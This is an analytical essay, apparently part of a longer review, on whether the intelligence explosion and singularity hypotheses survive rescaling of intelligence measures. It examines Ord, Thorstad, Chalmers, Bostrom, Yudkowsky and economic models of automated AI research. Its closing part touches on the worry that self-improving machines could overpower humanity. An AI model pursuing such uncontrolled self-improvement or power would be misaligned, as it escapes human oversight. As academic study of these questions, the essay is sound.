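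### Ord's reply about chess

Ord objects to papers that say chess programs are improving only linearly. Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in strength.

Since 400 points mean ten times the strength, a chess program that gains 242 points with a tenfold increase in computing power becomes about four times as strong. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019. At that rate, their strength doubled about every 3.2 years.

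Thorstad is still right that performance grew sublinearly, since ten times the computing power brought only four times the strength. But performance grew linearly at best only when measured by ratings. Ord doesn't claim that strength is the correct measure, and thinks it is unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential.

A program's results against one fixed opponent would give another shape. If the program starts level with the opponent and gains 400 rating points every decade, its expected score per game rises from 0.5 to 0.91 after one decade, 0.99 after two and 0.999 after three. The score therefore rises by 0.41 in the first decade but only by about 0.01 in the third.

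Ord's reply also works for Go, though less securely. Thompson and colleagues inferred the programs' ranks from those of their human opponents and the number of handicap stones, then used a standard table to convert ranks into Elo ratings. The 246 points correspond to slightly more than a fourfold increase in strength only if the ratings in that table imply the correct odds of winning.

### Weather, proteins and oil

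The reply doesn't apply to weather forecasting, because an error in degrees isn't the logarithm of some more basic quantity. A defender of exponential progress could choose another natural measure, such as how many days ahead forecasters can predict, but this also supports Thorstad. According to the lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted, a thousandfold increase in computing power makes a five-day forecast about as accurate as a three-day forecast used to be, and a millionfold increase does the same for a seven-day forecast. Days have a unit and a true zero, and each thousandfold increase in computing power added about two days.

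Protein folding is less informative. The score measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one, and it can't exceed 100, so it could never grow exponentially for long. Equal gains in points can also represent very different improvements. Going from 60 to 66.7 removes about a sixth of the remaining gap to 100, while going from 86.6 to 93.3 removes half. The data also include only five programs, which makes it hard to tell one curve from another.

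The ordinary percentage is a sensible measure of success in oil drilling, even though it has a ceiling here too. If every well costs the same to drill, raising the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent halves the cost of each successful well. But the figure of 43 points needs some care, because BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold, which at that rate would have added more than 200 percentage points. Thompson and colleagues got the figure after removing a downward trend of 14 points a year, which they attribute to the easier wells running out. They also left out three other oil companies because the data were too sparse or unreliable.

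So Ord's reply works for chess and probably for Go, while weather remains a good example for Thorstad. The other two fields are weak evidence for either side. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity hypothesis to supply measures that consistently grow exponentially. Chess strength is one, and METR's time horizon, which appeared after Thorstad's paper, is another. Thorstad could still ask whether growth in either measure makes a system better at designing AI.

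### Intelligence as the logarithm of computing power

An AI model's chance of completing a task often follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, but a lopsided curve when plotted against computing power itself. Some people say that intelligence is the logarithm of computing power, and this pattern is one argument for their view. The pattern is a good reason to use a logarithmic scale on a chart, but it doesn't show that equal steps on that scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

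Studies of how language models improve with size provide a similar example. Thorstad notes that in these studies, a model's error on a test follows a power law in inputs such as computing power. Suppose the error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, and computing power grows tenfold each period.

| Computing power | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
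| Error | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1 divided by error | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Logarithm of 1 divided by error | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Share of the original error removed | 0 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The same fall in a model's error produces different growth curves depending on how we define intelligence. If we define intelligence as 1 divided by the error, intelligence grows exponentially, by 12 per cent each period. If we define it as the logarithm of that number, it grows linearly, and if we define it as the share of error removed, it grows more and more slowly.

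On a logarithmic scale, each extra unit of intelligence takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. This increase follows from the definition of the scale, so it isn't evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. We can learn more by measuring what extra computing power achieves, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. For example, each extra day of equally accurate weather forecasts has taken roughly 30 times as much computing power.

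### What survives rescaling

Rescaling a measure doesn't change which of two systems ranks higher, or when one overtook the other. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 whether we record its rating, its strength or the logarithm of its rating. Rescaling also doesn't change observable effects, such as the odds of winning a game, the error in a forecast or the number of chips a company needs to reach a given result.

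Some facts about feedback also remain true when the measure changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. It measures the quality of algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. It calculates the strength of the loop by multiplying two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent.

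Suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms raise capability by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 1.6 per cent. The strength of the loop is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. If we square the capability measure, 1 per cent better algorithms raise it by 1 per cent, but a 1 per cent rise in the squared measure speeds up discovery by only 0.8 per cent, so the product is still 0.8. Capability is an intermediate step in the loop, so the effects of rescaling it cancel out.

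The same thing happens with real data. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress in AI would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 per cent, which is below this threshold, though they think the effect has been rising. If Epoch had made each point twice as large, the threshold would be about 32 per cent and the estimate about 19 per cent, which is still too low.

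However, this test checks whether algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. Whether capability also accelerates depends on how we measure it. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithms could keep improving faster and faster while capability did not, for example if capability had a hard ceiling.

### Finite-time singularities

A finite-time singularity also survives many changes of scale, though exponential growth doesn't. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar in this sense. Suppose A passes every finite number before some date. Its base-10 logarithm passes 100 when A passes 10<sup>100</sup>, which happens before that date, and the same reasoning works for any other number. So the logarithm has a singularity on the same date.

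Taking logarithms can turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth, but it can't remove a singularity. If A grows at a rate of A ln A, it grows faster than exponentially but has no singularity, and its natural logarithm B grows exponentially. If A grows at a rate of A(ln A)<sup>2</sup>, it has a singularity. By the rule for rescaling, B then grows at a rate of B<sup>2</sup>, which is hyperbolic growth and also has a singularity.

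People worried about a singularity don't need to agree on whether to use a measure or its logarithm, but no finite set of measurements can establish that a singularity is coming. Ord points out that a singularity depends on how growth behaves at every level of ability, including levels no system has reached, so faster growth later could make up for slow growth over one range. Evidence that growth is speeding up is easier to get, but it depends on the scale used to measure ability. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, also distinguishes accelerating growth from singularities, and treats it as an open question whether improvements will compound from one generation of AI to the next.

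### Singularities that depend on the measure

A singularity can disappear if we switch to a measure with a ceiling. Hutter illustrates this with the chess scale that replaces each score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*). Suppose the best program has an original score of *t* at time *t*, so that it plays perfectly at time 1. Its score on the new scale is 1/(1 − *t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, while its original score rises steadily to 1.

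| Time | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score *I* | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1/(1 − *I*) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |
| Logarithm of 1/(1 − *I*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | infinite |

The original score rises linearly and stops at 1. On the transformed scale, the same program's score has a singularity at time 1, and taking the logarithm doesn't remove it. Hutter thinks this mathematical singularity probably wouldn't involve a real intelligence explosion, since the program has only learned to play chess perfectly.

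Hutter also suggests that small differences near a ceiling could matter, because in a society of very intelligent agents a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a split second can decide a race. If so, a scale that spreads out the highest scores could describe the consequences better than the original score.

Ord describes such cases using a distinction from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that contained a singularity at the event horizon, the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a "coordinate singularity", produced by the way Schwarzschild had labeled positions in space and time. The singularity at the black hole's center is an "essential singularity", which no change of coordinates can remove.

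Ord's example of a coordinate singularity in AI is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI system fails half its tasks at first, and its failure rate falls by 10 percentage points a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Average number of tasks per failure | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | infinite |

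The number of tasks per failure grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite in year 5, but only because the system stops making mistakes on this kind of task. A pocket calculator has already reached the same point for adding small numbers. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this measure, and that a system with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience.

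A measure can also become infinite because it covers too little. Ord considers an AI system with unlimited effective compute, which could solve many problems. But much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On other tasks, performance might level off however much computing power the system had. A singularity in effective compute therefore might not make the system better than humans at everything.

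An essential singularity in intelligence is harder to define. Physicists can calculate quantities that are the same in all coordinates, such as some measures of curvature, and check whether those become infinite. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent. We can give any measure A a ceiling by replacing it with A/(1 + A), which never exceeds 1. If that were enough to show that a singularity is not essential, no singularity would be. So we have to judge whether the measure with the ceiling captures everything we care about. The percentage of correct answers does for a calculator, but it may not for a system that can keep finding new and harder problems to solve.

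### Alexander's knowing agents

A very different measure seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, imagines agents that list mathematical truths forever without error. A computer program could generate everything they know. Alexander measures their intelligence with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2 and so on is ω, followed by ω + 1 and ω + 2.

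A computer program can describe an ordinal. A program that prints nothing describes 0. A program that prints only valid descriptions of ordinals describes the smallest ordinal larger than all of those ordinals. On this measure, an agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a valid description.

This scale allows a kind of growth that ordinary numbers don't. If each generation of machines scores one point higher than the last, the scores will eventually pass any finite number but never reach ω. Alexander imagines a master agent that designs better and better agents forever while keeping all of them less intelligent than itself.

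Alexander proves that an agent must be more intelligent than another if it knows the other's code and knows that everything the other knows is true.

1. Ann knows Ben's code, so she can write a program that prints every description of an ordinal that Ben knows to be valid.
2. She knows that Ben is truthful, so she knows that all these descriptions really are valid.
3. Her program therefore describes an ordinal larger than any that Ben knows how to describe.
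4. Ann knows a valid description of this larger ordinal, so her intelligence is higher than Ben's.

The designer of a machine presumably knows its code and wants it to be truthful. If the designer also knows that the machine is truthful, then on this measure the machine must be less intelligent than its designer. Under these conditions, a system working alone can't design a more intelligent one.

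Rejecting the measure doesn't avoid the problem completely. A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps. Even from ω, the first step down must be to a finite number, which leaves only finitely many steps to zero. Alexander uses this to prove that there can be no endless chain of agents in which each knows the next one's code and truthfulness. The result does not involve how intelligent the agents are, so changing the scale of intelligence can't affect it.

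The theorem's assumptions are much harder to meet than they may sound. An engineer who trains a neural network can have a complete copy of it without knowing that everything it concludes is true, and in that case the theorem doesn't apply. Alexander also points out that two systems could each write part of a successor's code and keep that part secret from the other. Neither would then know the whole code, so the successor could be more intelligent than both.

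The measure also leaves out speed, because the agents have unlimited time to think. A programmer who understood a chess program completely could in principle work out its every move, but would still lose to it in a timed game. A machine could therefore rank below its designer on Alexander's scale and still be far better at research with a deadline, including research on AI.

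## Arguments for recursive improvement and the quantity each one needs

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves itself or builds a successor that is better at the same work. The loop may speed up or die out, depending on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Arguing for either outcome requires measuring some quantity, and people have used computing speed, intelligence itself, and the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed supply of chips.

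### Computing speed

Computing speed has the clearest unit. Ord describes a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed every couple of years, and Solomonoff supposed that AI systems would one day do the research that kept the doublings going. Each time computers doubled in speed, these systems would think twice as fast, so they would finish the next doubling in half the time.

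1. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on.
2. Call the total time for all the doublings S. Everything after the first doubling is a copy of the whole series at half the length, so S = 2 + S/2.
3. S is therefore four years. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so computing speed passes every finite level before the four years are over.

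Yudkowsky made the same argument in a 1996 essay. The argument requires AI good enough to do the research, but nobody has to say how intelligent that AI is, or whether it becomes more intelligent. The conclusion is only about speed. After ten doublings, the researchers would think 1,024 times as fast, which is what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

The total time can stay finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation of machines. Hans Moravec showed that this happens if the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times, and so on. If the first generation takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the second generation is only twice as fast as the first, the third three times, the fourth four times, and so on, the total time grows without limit, although the first 12,000 generations still take less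 than 20 years.

One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If chips doubled in capacity every two years over that period, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's model, each doubling would then take 57 per cent as long as the last one instead of 50 per cent, and the series would add up to 4.7 years instead of four. So a decline of this size would only delay the result.

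Physical work is a bigger problem. In the original model the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours, and in that time someone has to design a new kind of chip, build the factory, make the chips and install them. Suppose one year of every doubling is building work that faster thinking can't shorten. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, approaching one year each. Computing speed would still grow exponentially, eventually at twice the original rate, but there would be no singularity.

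### The proportionality thesis

The quantity in Chalmers's argument is intelligence itself. Its main premise, the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. Suppose a designer who scores 100 on some scale can build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, so according to the thesis it can build one that scores 10 per cent higher again, at 121. That machine can build one that scores about 133, and so on.

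This requires a scale with a true zero. If we subtract 50 from every score, the ranking and all the differences stay the same, but the designer now scores 50 and the first two machines score 60 and 71. The first machine is now 20 per cent above its designer but the second is only 18 per cent above the first, so the thesis, which held for the old scores, fails for the new ones. On an interval scale we would have no reason to prefer either set. The thesis still holds if we square the original scores, because each machine is then 21 per cent above its designer.

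Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes a later version, in which a δ increase in intelligence yields a δ increase in the intelligence of the systems designed. If δ is a percentage, this is the same claim as before. But if δ is a number of points, the claim needs only an interval scale, and the machines score 110, 120, 130 and so on. The same sentence can therefore imply exponential or linear growth from one generation to the next.

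The thesis also doesn't guarantee that machines improve. If a designer that scores 100 can only build a machine that scores 90, and that machine can only build one that scores 81, ability to design is still proportional to intelligence. Chalmers's argument therefore requires a first designer that can build something better than itself. It also requires each step to be quick enough.

As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average human. He says the difference between their design abilities was relatively small but led to the difference "between a computer and nothing of importance". If small differences between designers lead to large differences between their designs, growth might be even faster than proportional.

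Thorstad makes two objections. One is that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. People who doubt the intelligence explosion deny that returns will stay high over many rounds of improvement. One early success is little evidence about that, and they can accept that returns were high in Turing's day.

The other objection is to Chalmers's inference from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, design ability doesn't rise in proportion to intelligence even among humans.

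Chalmers can answer this because his argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. He could replace "intelligence" with a narrower capacity, as long as systems with more of it can build systems with still more. Skill at designing AI is an obvious candidate, and we could measure it by how long a system takes to reach a given research result. A system that needs half the time would be twice as good. But the argument would then predict an explosion only in that skill. To conclude that machines would far surpass us at science or strategy, Chalmers would also have to show that these abilities rise with skill at designing AI.

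The Turing example doesn't support this narrower version. As Thorstad points out, it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed could design other machines. It also isn't clear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, since his achievements are evidence that it was large.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book splits the problem into two parts. Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for the quality of the effort. (Yudkowsky's measure of the same name counts results in bits.) Recalcitrance is the amount of effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. This gives a simple equation:

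rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

If a team supplies 100 units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes 20 to add, intelligence rises by five units a month. As the system becomes more intelligent, it can supply more of the effort itself. In the invented example below, optimization power is proportional to intelligence. In every row, intelligence starts at 1 and grows at the same initial rate.

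| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Start | 9 months | 17 months | 18 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | linear |
| stays the same | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | exponential |
| falls in proportion | 1 | 2 | 18 | infinite | hyperbolic |

Bostrom's own model resembles the last row. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. For this growth to occur, either recalcitrance has to fall as the system improves, or optimization power has to rise faster than intelligence.

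Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what happens if recalcitrance rises instead. If it rises linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a constant number of units a year, as in the first row. Recalcitrance could easily rise this way if a system makes the easiest improvements first.

Benthall also points out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. This makes it hard to say whether recalcitrance is rising or falling. Suppose each extra point of intelligence takes one unit of effort, so going from 10 to 20 takes ten units and going from 20 to 40 takes twenty. Recalcitrance is then constant. If we instead counted each doubling as one point, recalcitrance would double with every point, although the work would be the same.

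Bostrom gives some reasons to expect low recalcitrance that don't depend on a scale. Engineers who had produced the first computer emulation of a human brain could simplify it to make it run faster. A system that had learned from a small collection of texts could then read the whole Library of Congress. Developers could also buy more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but thinks Bostrom infers too much from them. He argues that humanity has had the Library of Congress for a long time, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain emulations might soon bring diminishing returns.

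Benthall argues that recalcitrance is high for one important ability, predicting events from data. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose its starting assumptions before it has seen any data, and to get more data it has to interact with the world. These limits are real, but they matter only to a system that is close to them. A program that wastes 99 per cent of its computing time could still become a hundred times as fast on the same hardware. Benthall's argument therefore doesn't establish whether self-improvement would stop just above the human level or far beyond it.

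### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how much better at thinking an AI system becomes when it works on improving its own thinking. To explain why the amount matters, he describes the first self-sustaining human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

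In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return can therefore produce growth 1,200 times as fast if generations are shorter.

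Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium, and uses *k* only as a metaphor for three views about AI.

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. Most problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so a system that works on itself soon gains almost nothing. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
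- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. The world economy already behaves like this, with discoveries paying for further discoveries and growth staying roughly exponential. AI would gradually speed this up, and no single system would contribute more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above 1. This is the view Yudkowsky defends. Humans invented agriculture, science and computers, but couldn't use the profits to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could make the equivalent improvements to itself.

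Unlike neutrons, the return on thinking is hard to count. The argument for a fizzle adds points of performance to hours of work, as if a point were worth exactly one more hour. Suppose an AI system does 1,000 hours of work on itself and its gain in points is the base-10 logarithm of those hours, which is 3. Adding the 3 to the original 1,000 and repeating the calculation gives a second gain of 3.001, so the process seems to have stopped.

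A point might be worth much more than that. If each point makes the system several times as fast, the next 1,000 hours of work take far less time. Since each new point requires ten times as much work as the last, progress speeds up only if each point makes the system more than ten times as fast. To tell whether progress will fizzle or explode, we therefore need to know how much more research the system can do for a given improvement in performance.

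Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes mainly from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". We can measure the time between species in years, but we have no unit for the gain in intelligence, and the second step may have been smaller or larger than the first. It is also unclear whether engineers would find the same steps easy.

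### Efficiency and the size of the workforce

The economic models that measure AI's efficiency provide such an exchange rate, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies a company can run on the same chips. Ord shows how this leads to a threshold.

1. Let A be the efficiency of AI researchers and C the computing power that runs them. The amount of AI labor is then L = CA.
2. Economists often assume that technology improves at a rate of δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>, where δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labor helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find.
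3. Replacing L with CA gives a rate of δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.
4. To get the percentage growth rate, divide by A. If C stays fixed, the result is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. The threshold is 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a company that starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Each time efficiency doubles, so does the number of researchers.

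| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas become harder to find in both cases. In the first case, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

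The threshold compares amounts of research with amounts of computing power, so using it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. But the company gets more researchers rather than smarter ones, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion".

Even at the start, the AI workforce could be equivalent to millions of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) each day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks meant to take a human researcher up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run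 than today's systems.

### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate the return from historical data by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Forethought collected central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for programs that learn from rewards and 3.5 for solving logic problems. The range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4. Chan and colleagues cite newer estimates for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 and two of the three ranges extending below 1.

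With the average of those three estimates, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, if the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed it. They set λ to 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord's version of the model doesn't allow λ to be above 1. If we lower λ to 1 and keep the same return, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months.

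The estimates also have more serious weaknesses. Some measure the amount of research by the number of people who published papers in a field, so the result depends on how the field is defined. Computing power was also growing rapidly over the same period, and may have caused some of the improvements that the estimates attribute to researchers. If so, the return would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

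The estimates Chan and colleagues discuss also measure how efficiently developers can train AI systems, but the size of the workforce depends on how efficiently the systems run. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable system, but doesn't by itself let the company run more copies. To treat a more capable system as equivalent to more copies, we would have to say how many ordinary researchers a better researcher is worth, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this.

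Forethought counts a new ability as a doubling if it raises AI's total intellectual output as much as doubling efficiency would. The definition is clear, but nobody has used it to measure AI's progress. Forethought therefore guesses that new abilities might raise the return by up to a factor of two. It estimates that the overall return is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 after allowing for a fixed supply of chips. The second range leaves open whether progress would speed up.

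### Smarter researchers and more of them

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. If they were equivalent, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and measures efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

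Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which slows the research. In Tadepalli's model, extra work on some tasks can only partly make up for too little work on others, so when AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises research output only about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

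Tadepalli notes that the level of technology in this model "has no natural units", but the returns don't depend on the choice of unit. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each has to be above 1 for an explosion. The range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so that return could be above or below 1. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with different plausible values, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. The share was zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

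Tadepalli gets the figure for capability from METR's time horizon by estimating what share of research tasks fall within it. This makes the time horizon an input to an argument about self-improvement, but the result depends on how long AI research tasks are and whether METR's tasks are a good guide to them.

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu examined how four AI companies had divided their spending between staff and computing power as prices changed. A huge AI workforce could make progress on a fixed supply of chips if companies could easily replace experiments with more thinking, but otherwise the researchers would spend their time waiting for results.

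The answer depended on what Whitfill and Wu counted. Thinking was a good substitute for raw computing power, but not at all for the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. The second way of counting makes sense if a method that works in a small model often fails in a large one. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a figure from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Their data therefore can't show which way of counting is right.

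### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time and shows that it matters more for a singularity than the size of each improvement.

Suppose one laboratory finishes a new system every six months, and each system's score is the square of the previous one's. A second laboratory's systems gain only one point each time, but each generation takes half as long as the one before: six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Infinitely many of these generations fit into one year, so the second laboratory's score passes any finite number before the year ends. The first laboratory's score grows far more with each generation, but it is still finite after a century because the laboratory has finished only 200 systems.

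The first laboratory's doubling time also shrinks toward zero, since each six-month step contains more doublings than the last. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily short. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Forethought replies that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model better. This can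 work for many rounds, but a company that wants the most capable model has a reason to train for longer.

If generation time has a minimum and each generation improves on the last by a fixed percentage, Ord expects an explosion to have several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and the generations get shorter. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it eventually levels off as the systems approach some limit.

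### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI already does a large share of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues report that it wrote a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. It completed 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

These percentages don't measure how much faster research has become. If programming takes up 30 per cent of a project and AI makes that part instant, the project takes 70 per cent as long as before and the research goes only 1.4 times as fast. The saving may be smaller if people have to check the code.

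Heavy use of AI may not speed up progress. Chan and colleagues note that Google reports using AI to some degree in almost all its coding, technical design and work on research ideas. But if ideas are getting harder to find, progress at such a company would slow down without extra researchers. AI might be supplying just enough extra work to keep the pace steady, in which case it would be a major cause of the gains without speeding them up.

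Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet raised productivity enough for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting closer. To measure the return to research more accurately, they would need to know how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use the same three categories to calculate how fast research effort is growing. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and by one estimate the efficiency of AI software grows tenfold a year. If staff were the only input, the return would be between about 2 and 3. If computing power for research has grown faster than staff, as seems likely, the return is lower, but only the companies know how much lower.

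## Whether conclusions about danger need a scale of intelligence

People worry about an intelligence explosion mainly because it might produce machines that could overpower humanity. If that conclusion depends on treating intelligence as an amount, the difficulties in measuring intelligence also weaken the case for worrying. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, raised this objection.

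### Davis's review and the replies

Davis thinks Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single, well-defined value. Davis thinks Bostrom's argument depends on this assumption, though Bostrom could answer that it only simplifies the analysis. Without the assumption, there is much less reason to expect machines to go quickly from human level to far beyond it. Speed, brain size and memory are real quantities, but we don't know how they relate to intelligence. Davis accepts Yudkowsky's claim that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse, but it doesn't follow that engineers will cross the smaller gap faster. Because people like Einstein are rare, we know less about what made him exceptional than about the mental processes everyone shares.

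Davis also doubts that much more intelligence would bring much more power. Bostrom points out that a small increase in brain size and complexity made humans spectacularly powerful. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to a mouse. Davis asks whether the difference might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice.

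The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply notes that Bostrom called the single dimension a simplification and described the equations as "intended for illustration only". Bostrom had also argued that we would learn almost nothing from finding that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, because the AI might just be a bundle of special programs for solving IQ questions.

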